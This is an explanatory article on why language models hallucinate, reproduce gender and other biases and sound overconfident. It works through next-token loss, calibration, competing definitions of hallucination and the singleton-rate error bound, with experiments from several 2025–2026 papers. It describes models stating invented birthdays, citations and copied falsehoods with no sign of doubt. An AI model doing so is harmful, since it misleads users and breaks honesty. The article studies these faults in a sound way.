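# Hallucination, bias and overconfidence in language models as consequences of predicting text

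## How a language model learns from text

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training. These systems have three well-known faults. They state invented facts (called hallucination), they repeat prejudices about groups of people, and they sound equally confident whether the answer is right or wrong. A common explanation is that all three faults come from how the models learn. Developers fit them to text that people have written, and predicting text is a different task from telling the truth, treating people fairly or showing doubt. How much of that explanation is correct depends on a few details of the training, most of which involve only simple arithmetic.

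### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, often including the space before it. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026). Other languages need more tokens per word. For example, a German title of 12 words in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) splits into 27 tokens. Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before training starts. The larger models described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

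For each entry the model computes a score, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four. The model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Add "all" to the text, run the model again, and "the" now gets 0.77. The probability of the two words together is the product, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same rule covers a text of any length:

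p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given the tokens so far". These products shrink fast. Twenty tokens at 0.5 each give a sentence a probability of about one in a million, and that figure has nothing to do with whether the sentence is true. A clumsy way of putting a fact gets a far lower probability than a familiar way of putting the same fact.

### Three prompts

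A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue, such as "The capital of France is". Encyclopedias, schoolbooks and travel pages repeatedly complete this sentence with "Paris", so a good predictor assigns nearly all its probability to that word and a little to others, such as "a" or "also".

Suppose the text to be continued is "Mia Holdner was born on", where the invented name stands for any private person whose birthday appears in the training text at most once. A good predictor can still tell that a date comes next, that it will be in one of a few formats, and that it won't be April 31st. But if the birthday is missing from the training text, the best available forecast gives each day of the year a probability of roughly 1 in 365. "I don't know" gets almost no probability, because sentences that begin this way rarely continue that way. *Evaluating large language models for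 accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between birthdays and capitals, and builds on it to prove that some false statements must follow.

Suppose that when "The engineer said that" is followed by "he" or "she" in the training text, the pronoun is "he" four times out of five. A good predictor will divide its probability between the two pronouns in the same proportion. Jurafsky and Martin similarly note that a model that sees "The professor said that he" often enough may come to associate professors with men. Real skews do not always run in the expected direction. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found that one base model overrepresented women relative to US labor statistics in nearly all of 84 occupations.

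### The training loss

Training resembles a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and is told the right answer after each wrong guess. The model receives a passage and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then checks which token actually came next. The penalty, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the largest penalties come from treating the actual next token as almost impossible.

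After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the average loss. It then moves to the next batch, always feeding in the real text rather than the model's predictions. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and most of the other K2-Horizon models on about 22 trillion.

What does all this adjusting aim at? The engineer prompt gives a case small enough to compute. Count only the places where "he" or "she" follows, in the supposed proportion of 80 to 20, and try out different forecasts:

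| Probability given to "he" | Cost when "he" follows | Cost when "she" follows | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |

The average loss is lowest when the forecast is 0.80, the frequency in the text. A forecast of 0.50 gives a higher average loss, and so does an exaggerated one. Matching the frequency in the data is best in general because, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets out, the average loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. The constant reflects how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree.

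The loss also penalizes unfounded certainty, as long as that certainty is in the model's probabilities. On the birthday prompt, a model that gives every date a probability of 1 in 365 has a loss of 5.9 per birthday. A model that, without evidence, gives one date a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of 8.2.

However, almost no long passage occurs twice, so for most contexts the text contains no frequency to match. The model therefore has to apply what it has learned from similar passages. Much of its quality depends on how well it does this, which the loss formula does not specify.

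The formula uses only the model's probabilities and the token that came next, with no label for whether the text is true, fair or well founded. If a web page has "The capital of France is Lyon", by mistake or as a joke, the training step raises the probability of "Lyon" by the same rule that elsewhere raises "Paris". The model learns to give "Paris" a higher probability because writers put it there far more often. The 80 percent for "he" might reflect the share of men among engineers, the habits of novelists, or which websites the developers happened to collect, and the loss would be the same in each case. A birth date for Mia Holdner counts the same whether the writer copied it from a birth register or made it up.

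A text predictor learns something about the world. Jurafsky and Martin point out that completing "The square root of 4 is" takes arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* takes literary history. People write true things often enough that a model must learn many facts to predict their text well. But it learns them through frequency and pattern, and where those are missing, as with the birthday, a base model has no separate way to check whether a statement is true.

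### From probabilities to sentences

To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The simplest rule, called greedy decoding, is to always pick the most likely token. It gives the same output every time, and Jurafsky and Martin note that this output tends to be generic and repetitive. The usual alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" would follow "So long and thanks for" 44% of the time. Each odd token is rare, but there are so many of them that plain sampling picks one fairly often, and the sentence stops making sense.

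A setting called temperature allows methods between these two. The program divides every score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the toy example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. Near zero, the method becomes greedy decoding. Temperatures well above 1 flatten the distribution, and at 10 the four words all have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

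The choice of setting hardly matters for the France prompt, but it does for the engineer prompt. Counting only the two pronouns, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "he" from 0.80 to 0.94, and greedy decoding raises it to 1, so the output can be more lopsided than the training text. Any of these settings produces a birthday for Mia Holdner, but a single date doesn't show that the probability was spread over 365 days, which accurately reflected the missing evidence. Sharpton and colleagues recommend low temperatures, 0.0 to 0.3, for factual work. This makes answers more consistent, which is useful, but a consistent birthday can still be a guess, and repetition may make it look like a fact the model has learned.

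The model also does not go back to change what it has written. Once it has written "March", it continues with a day and a year to go with it. In training it always continued real text, but in use it continues its own output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) attributes the accumulation of errors in longer texts to this mismatch.

### From base model to assistant

A model trained only to predict text, called a base model, makes an awkward assistant. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early one that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced a similar request about gravity, which is a plausible continuation if the text is a list of exercises. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with imitation, in which developers collect instructions with good answers and train the model to predict the answers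 token by token, with the same loss as before. Preference training follows, in which people, or a model standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better, and the training raises the probability of the preferred one. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The steps vary between models. For its largest model, the K2 Team first continued plain text prediction on 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens. It then trained separate versions by reinforcement learning in five areas, one of which included declining to answer, merged them, and finished with a round of imitation. Preference training and reinforcement learning no longer aim to match text frequencies, so a fault in the finished assistant may have a source other than prediction.

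### Calibration

A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) likewise defines a calibrated language model as one for which a fraction p of the answers given with confidence p are correct. This confidence can be either the probability the model computes or the confidence it expresses in words, and the two can differ widely.

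The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers. Here are ten invented answers, five of them correct:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
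| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error is 0.17, nearly all of it from overconfidence in the top row. Ten answers are far too few for a real measurement. The last row, for example, has only one answer, so its accuracy can only be 0 or 1. Even with thousands of answers, the result depends on how they are grouped. A system that assigned 0.5 to all ten answers would also score a perfect 0, but it wouldn't help its user tell the good answers from the bad.

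Text prediction tends to produce calibration for the reason the pronoun table showed. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a large set of tokens that come next only 60 percent of the time. Counting each case as a hit or a miss, its average loss is 0.98, and lowering those probabilities to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.67. Training adjusts the model to make reductions like this. Kalai and colleagues make the argument compactly for whole texts. Suppose we take all texts whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and rescale all probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s equals the share of the model's own output that falls in this group minus the share of the training text that does. If the shares differ, the slope is not zero and a small change in s lowers the loss, so the model has not yet reached a minimum.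 The argument assumes a model flexible enough to make this adjustment, and it covers a single threshold, whereas expected calibration error covers every level of confidence.

Calibration also concerns how well a model's probabilities match the training text. *Know When You're Wrong* adds the condition that the text must be representative of the task, and a model calibrated on text that repeats a popular error will give that error a high probability. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that base models are roughly calibrated, while Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that post-training makes calibration worse. Even perfect calibration doesn't supply a missing fact such as Mia Holdner's birthday. A model that gives each date a probability of 1 in 365 is calibrated, but the date it prints will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

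## What counts as a hallucination

If a model gives a birthday for Mia Holdner with no evidence and no sign of doubt, almost anyone would call the answer a hallucination. Researchers disagree about other cases. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user supplies a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who tests general knowledge would not, because it is true.

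### Four definitions

The oldest definition of hallucination in work on language is unfaithfulness to a source. Liu and colleagues trace it to research on machine translation around 2019, where a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the original text. Researchers on summarization then applied the word to anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true. They also introduced the now-standard distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something a reader cannot verify from it. Suppose an article reports that a company missed its sales forecast. A summary saying the company beat the forecast contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds the number of employees, which the article never mentions, contains an extrinsic one, even if the number is correct.

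A chatbot often has no document to be faithful to, so many researchers now use a broader definition, in which a hallucination is any false statement about the world. A third definition counts any statement that the training text does not support. This definition is the most relevant to what causes hallucinations, but few people outside the developer can search the training text. A fourth counts only confident errors, which excludes a wrong answer that comes with "I'm not sure".

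Liu and colleagues try to combine these definitions into one. Under their definition, anyone who measures hallucination must choose a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). Each claim in an answer is then labelled true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The Holmes dispute is then a disagreement about conflict policy. *HalluWorld* (2026) applies the scheme to small artificial worlds, including chess positions, where a program can compute the truth of every claim. The leading models made few errors about what they could observe directly, but still made errors about earlier observations and the consequences of actions.

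The scheme leaves out most extrinsic hallucinations, although readers would want a warning about an invented figure that nobody can check. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model invents a capital and a population for Freedonia, a country that exists only in a Marx Brothers film. The capital counts as a hallucination because a retrieved article rules out any real capital, but the population does not count because it is merely unknown.

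### Hard cases

Four awkward cases show where the definitions disagree. Only the last one involves a source document.

| Case | Unfaithful to a source? | False about the world? | Unsupported by the training text? | Confidently wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real paper, cited with the wrong year | No source | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A lucky guess at Mia Holdner's birthday | No source | No | Yes | No |
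| An invented street in a story the user asked for | No source | Makes no claim about the world | Yes | No |
| An accurate summary of a false article | No | Yes | Depends on the text | Yes, unless it credits the article |

If one false claim makes a citation a hallucination, a real paper cited with the wrong year gets the same label as a paper that does not exist, even though the reader can still find the real one. Scoring each claim separately is fairer, because the title and authors count as correct and only the year counts as wrong.

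A birthday that the model guesses correctly by luck is harder to classify. A test that checks only for truth marks it correct, but the model produced it the same way it produces the 364 wrong dates, and the user has no better reason to rely on it. For understanding causes, the lucky guess counts as a hallucination too.

The street is harmless because the user asked for fiction. The story is the reference world, and a model can still contradict it, for example by having a dead character reappear alive. The false claim in the summary comes from the article. Adding "according to the article" would make the summary true under every definition, but without those words a reader may take the claim as the model's own answer.

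Defining a hallucination as a false or unsupported statement that the model presents without any sign of doubt handles these cases reasonably well. The word "unsupported" covers guesses that happen to be right. The condition about doubt takes account of the reader, whom most taxonomies leave out, as Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. A hedged falsehood that the user notices and discounts does less harm than a confident one that the user acts on, but taxonomies that only compare text with a reference give both the same label.

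### Separating confident errors from doubt

Most researchers have not included confidence in their definition of hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 text-model papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as unfaithfulness to a source, and 4% as inconsistency within an answer. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty and 4 reported having done so in their own work. The survey is small and its respondents volunteered, but they answered before seeing the paper's new taxonomy.

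Kim and colleagues propose a test that needs no access to the inside of the model. Take a question that the model has answered wrongly. Ask it again in about ten paraphrases that give no hints, and vary the instructions and the temperature as well. There are three possible results:

- If any version gets the correct answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from psychology. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know that it was Noah.
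- If every version gets a wrong answer and none gets an expression of doubt, the error is a *confabulation*, after the clinical term for false memories that fill a gap.
- If no version gets the correct answer but at least one gets an "I don't know" or similar, the label is *expressed uncertainty*, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination.

They chose ten paraphrases because by then the labels largely agreed with those from a pool of 30. The wording of the instructions mattered far more. Here is how the errors divided when all the instructions asked only for an answer, and when the researchers added one that included "If uncertain, say: I don't know":

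| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With the "I don't know" option added | 4% | 64% | 32% |

So most of the confabulations were on questions where the model would express doubt if the prompt invited it. This is encouraging, but the labels oddly apply to questions rather than to single answers. A user may ask a question in the ordinary way and get a confident falsehood. If the model would have answered "I don't know" to a different prompt, the question is labeled "expressed uncertainty", and the falsehood the user read doesn't count as a hallucination.

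A lucky guess can also pass Kim and colleagues' test, which takes a single correct answer as evidence that the knowledge is accessible. A model that guessed independently each time would get a birthday right at least once in ten tries about 3% of the time, but a yes-or-no question 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses. In the typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases produced the correct answer. Some of these cases are probably facts that the model has learned weakly, and others may be guesses.

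The researchers then re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia and other short factual questions. They report three findings.

Corrections work much better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Of the errors they flagged, methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of semantic illusions and 4% of confabulations. Only methods that bring in outside knowledge did clearly better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. Kim and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't simply follow from defining a confabulation as an error that rephrasing does not fix, because the methods saw only the original question and the gap also appears for methods that do no rephrasing.

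Second, uncertainty-based detectors respond most strongly to answers that express uncertainty, giving them an average hallucination score of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. When the labels took the "I don't know" instruction into account, the detectors missed half of the few confabulations that remained. A detector can therefore score well partly by flagging answers that readers can already see are uncertain.

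Third, the best signal depends on the type of error. The wording of an answer reveals expressed uncertainty. Disagreement between repeated answers is most useful for correcting semantic illusions, and the model's internal computations are best for detecting confabulations.

The first finding is more reliable, at least for short factual questions and models of this size. The difference between 30% and 4% is several times the spread in those figures. The difference between 0.61 and 0.54 is small compared with the spread among the seven detectors, which is more than 0.2.

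### Mistakes, lies and bullshit

Everyday language has other words for false statements, and most of them describe the speaker's state of mind. A person who makes an honest mistake believes the false statement and meant to get it right. A liar believes the statement is false and wants the listener to accept it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt added another category, bullshit, for speech without concern for the truth. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* gives the example of politicians who may not know what is true and just want to seem competent. Bullshit need not be false, but in the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

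The Language Log post takes its title from a 2024 article by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who argue that Frankfurt's term fits chatbots better than "hallucination" does. They reason that if a chatbot has no intentions, it has no intention to tell the truth. If it has intentions, those intentions come from its being designed to produce convincing, human-like text, and truth matters only as far as it helps with that. Either way, the chatbot produces what they call soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing, and they accept that applying this term to a chatbot depends on controversial views about the mind. They object to "hallucination" because it suggests that a normally reliable kind of perception has gone wrong, whereas a language model perceives nothing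 and produces false sentences by the same process as true ones.

One reply is that the argument still assumes the model has a mind. Indifference is ordinarily an attitude, and a stone is not indifferent to the truth just because it has no attitudes. Speaking also seems to require an intention to communicate, which a model may lack. A revised version of the argument defines bullshit by the system's process instead of its attitudes. On this definition, a system bullshits when it answers a factual question and nothing in the system has assessed whether the answer is true. Bullshit then depends on how a particular system works, and developers could remove it by adding a check against reliable sources.

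The premise about design is also less accurate for assistants than for base models, because reinforcement learning can reward correct answers. Müller and colleagues note evidence that models compute usable estimates of their own accuracy, which fits badly with complete indifference to truth. The term "bullshit" is also little help in measurement, because if it covers everything a chatbot writes, including "The capital of France is Paris", it can't separate errors from correct statements.

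"Hallucination" implies perception, "confabulation" implies a gap in memory, "mistake" and "lie" imply beliefs, and "bullshit" implies at least an attitude to truth. Many researchers would prefer "fabrication", which describes the output more closely, though it can still suggest intent. Identifying a hallucination in the sense above requires only the text, a standard of truth or support, and a check of whether the text expresses doubt. Calling it a lie would also require evidence that the model represented the true answer and gave a false one in order to mislead. A semantic illusion is not enough evidence of this, because the model may not have retrieved the correct answer.

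### Falsehoods copied from people

Some false answers repeat false statements that people make, rather than being invented by the model. For example, people often write that the color red enrages bulls, although the movement of the cape provokes them. A model that has learned this sentence from its training text has predicted the text well. Müller and colleagues list TruthfulQA, a test from 2022, as a probe for such "imitative falsehoods".

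Copied falsehoods count as hallucinations if the standard is truth about the world, but not if it is support in the training text. They resemble bias more than they resemble the invented birthday, where the training text lacks the fact and the model fills in a plausible date. In both the claim about bulls and the engineer who is "he" four times out of five, the model reproduces a clear pattern in the text. The main difference is that anyone can check the claim about bulls against the facts, while the skew toward "he" appears only over many sentences, any one of which may be fine. A false claim about the crime rate of an immigrant group is both a copied falsehood and a bias.

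The test by Kim and colleagues does not separate copied falsehoods from gaps. A model will probably repeat a popular error across ten paraphrases, so the test labels the error confabulation, which they interpret as a sign that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or cannot access it. But the model may have learned the error well from many pages. More text of the same kind would fill a gap like the missing birthday, but it would reinforce the error about bulls.

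## Why a model trained on true text still says false things

Even if developers could remove every false sentence from the training text, a base model trained on the rest would still make false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove this in their 2026 *Nature* article for facts that follow no pattern, under assumptions that real text only partly meets.

The result can't cover every conceivable model. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites its true training text. But both predict new text badly, and the proof is about models that predict it well. It has four premises:

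1. The training text contains no errors.
2. The base model is roughly calibrated, because minimizing the usual loss tends to make it so.
3. Any language model also works as a classifier, a program that sorts statements into valid and erroneous ones. If the classifier makes many mistakes, the model must produce many errors.
4. For some facts, such as a birthday missing from the training text, no classifier does better than chance.

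### Using a model as a classifier

A language model computes a probability for any statement, so it can be used to classify statements by accepting those whose probability exceeds a threshold. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements. For a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates, that is 1/364, or about 0.27%. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text, and are therefore true, and the other half are false statements picked at random. Random guessing would classify half of them correctly.

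Their Theorem 1 connects mistakes on this test with the errors the model makes when it generates text:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. The letters stand for "is it valid".
- |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of plausible but erroneous ones.
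- δ is the miscalibration. Take all the statements above the threshold, add up the probability the model gives them, and compare it with their share of the source text. δ is the difference.

The proof is short. The classifier can make a mistake by accepting a false statement or by rejecting a true one.

If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. False statements make up half of the test in equal shares, so each one accounts for only 1/(2|E|) of it. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

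If the classifier rejects true statements, the model has given them too little probability. Suppose these statements make up 30% of the source text. They are then 15% of the test, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. A calibrated model must also put 30% of its own output below the threshold. Little of that output can be true, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the 30% must be errors, and 30% is twice the 15% that the classifier got wrong.

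Mia Holdner's birthday shows how the terms work together. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that the source text always gives the date when the question comes up, and compare four models:

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the date | 0 | 0 | None | 0% |
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 0.50 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
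| Gives one wrong date 0.9 and spreads the rest | 0.50 | 0.9 | 9.7% | Nearly 100% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.50 | 1 | None | 0% |

The bound is almost exact for the model that spreads its probability evenly. It is weaker for the overconfident model and the abstaining model because both are badly calibrated, but the overconfident model is nearly always wrong and the abstaining model never is. A model that hasn't learned the date has to be miscalibrated to avoid errors here, but miscalibration alone doesn't prevent them.

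The proof does not depend on the model writing one token at a time, because the errors it describes come from fitting the distribution of text. Some researchers blame token-by-token writing for hallucination, since a model can begin a sentence that it has no true way to finish. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded the *Nature* article, reply that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as next-token probabilities, so the two are statistically equivalent. The order may still matter for a real model with limited computing power.

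### Facts that appear once

To get a number from the theorem, we need to know how often the classifier is wrong, and therefore what share of the facts in new examples are missing from the training text. We can't count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share. If we remove a random example from the training text, the fact it states will be missing from the rest only if it appeared once. The share of training examples whose fact appears only once, called the singleton rate, is therefore a good estimate of the probability that the next example from the same source will state a fact missing from the training text.

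For unseen facts, the classifier can only guess. Kalai and colleagues show this with a neat trick. The missing birthday had no influence on training, so we may imagine that someone draws the true date at random after training has finished. Whichever dates the classifier accepts, it will then be wrong on half the test items on average. Theorem 1 doubles this half, so the whole share of unseen facts enters the bound:

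err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 appears because each question has two valid answers, one of them "I don't know". The term with N allows for bad luck in sampling, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability.

Take 100 million training examples about birthdays, of which 20 million state a birthday found nowhere else. The singleton rate is 0.20. The term for wrong answers is 2/364, or 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4, so the sampling term is 145.5/10,000, or 0.0146. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is

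0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

and at least 18% of its responses are wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that memorizes every date it has seen and guesses evenly among the rest. In this example it errs at most 20.1% of the time, so there is little room for a stronger bound. The sampling term matters more when there is less text. With one million examples and the same singleton rate, the bound is under 8%, and with ten thousand it is useless.

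The bound is about errors on people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The singletons only show how common such people are, and a model may well have memorized those 20 million birthdays. The 20% is a share of examples, not of people. If the other 80 million examples cover a million celebrities 80 times each, then 20 million of the 21 million people in the text are singletons. The 18% assumes that questions ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. Someone who asks only about obscure people will get wrong dates far more often.

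This argument gives no reason to expect errors about national capitals. Every capital appears many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound is zero or less. A model could still get capitals wrong for other reasons, but in practice models rarely do. By contrast, a date of death in a local obituary often appears only once, as do many facts in the minutes of town meetings.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an older version of the bound, without prompts or abstentions. Its example is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all such posts state something found nowhere else, about half of the posts a calibrated model writes will be false. Such a model can usefully suggest the next word on a phone, where "sandwich" is a good guess after "tuna", but the same probabilities produce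 false statements when the model writes whole posts.

Collecting more text may not help much. Kalai and Vempala point out that as many large collections grow, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same. Developers also remove duplicates from their training text.

### Facts that a model represents badly

Many false statements are about things that the training text covers well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test from May 2025 in which several models were asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1, and a model doesn't need any fact missing from its training text to find it. But the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of its letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled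 out the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

Theorem 1 covers this case too, because it doesn't matter why the classifier is wrong. An old kind of language model, the trigram model, makes the point exactly. It predicts each word from the previous two. Give it "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", where the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The model sees only "out of" in both cases, so no amount of training text will teach it which ending belongs where. For multiple-choice questions with C options and one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the theorem without the calibration term:

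err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest error rate that any classifier built from this kind of model can reach. Here C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so the trigram model must be wrong at least half the time.

Invented references, among the best-known hallucinations, probably belong here as well. The singleton bound probably explains few of them, because few references should be singletons. Authors want people to find their work, so a published article usually appears on the author's website, in a CV, in several indexes and in the reference lists of other articles. Kalai and Vempala concluded in 2023 that there is no statistical need for a model to invent references. They suggested limited capacity instead, since a model has to store titles and authors in the same parameters as everything else it learns. A plain database built from the same training text would do better.

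This explanation is plausible, but it works by elimination. No one can compute opt for a modern language model and a set of references, so the theorem does not predict how often the model will invent one. Which explanation is right also matters in practice. If models invent references because they lack capacity, a larger model or a database should fix the problem, but neither can supply a birthday that nobody wrote down.

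Some errors occur even though the model has the facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes someone who could be either of the two, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein until the question adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The error rates of eight model configurations ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many of the failures, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately. Hu and colleagues think that a frequent association, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, outweighs the rarer "did not". Their derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming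 the result. The experiment is more convincing, and it shows, as the semantic illusions of Kim and colleagues did, that missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

Kalai and colleagues list other causes in the 2025 preprint. Some problems are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key. Other questions differ from anything in the training text. For example, a model may go wrong when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because people rarely write about that comparison.

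### A test with controlled training text

The singleton bound is hard to test on a commercial model because outsiders can't count the facts in its training text. Miao and Kearns (2025) therefore made their own training text for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* ("monofact" is another word for singleton).

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. The facts were film records with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled the singleton rate by repeating some records many times and others rarely. They trained each model on 10,000 records, had it generate 10,000 new ones, and counted those that did not match a real film. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

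The bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate, so its slope of 1 does not imply a 100% hallucination rate at the highest singleton rate. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality itself, because the exact relationship varied too much between models and datasets, so their results support the direction of the effect more than its size.

They then fine-tuned four small language models (two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2) on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, models trained on text with fewer singletons hallucinated less.

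The theory also predicts that a model can hallucinate less if it is less well calibrated. To test this, Miao and Kearns made models overconfident by repeating a small part of the training text. In the smaller T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions, such as when a person's birthday is, stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving slowly under normal training.

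The 40% figure comes from T5, which has a separate part for reading the input. In the GPT-2 models, which are built more like today's chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. More importantly, these rates are for free generation, where the model picks its own subject. A model that has seen some biographies ten times more often will tend to write about those people, so a larger share of what it writes is true. This doesn't help a user who asks about someone else. Miao and Kearns also warn that repeated facts could turn up everywhere in a model's output.

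The experiment is still the best direct evidence for the singleton bound, because it varies only the frequency of the facts and keeps the type of model fixed. The published article lists Kalai and Vempala as reviewers, who are well placed to check the theory but have a stake in it.

### How well the premises hold

The assumption of error-free text is the least worrying. Real training text contains errors, but assuming it doesn't makes the result harder to prove. A model trained on text with errors will reproduce those too, even on subjects where the singleton rate is zero.

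Adding many examples of people saying "I don't know" to clean training text doesn't solve the problem. The singleton bound holds however many such examples there are, and the calibrated method from the proof shows why. Suppose that 30% of the people asked about a certain birthday reply that they don't know it. A calibrated model that has never seen the date will say "I don't know" 30% of the time and guess a date the other 70%, because it matches how often writers lack the answer even though it doesn't know the date itself.

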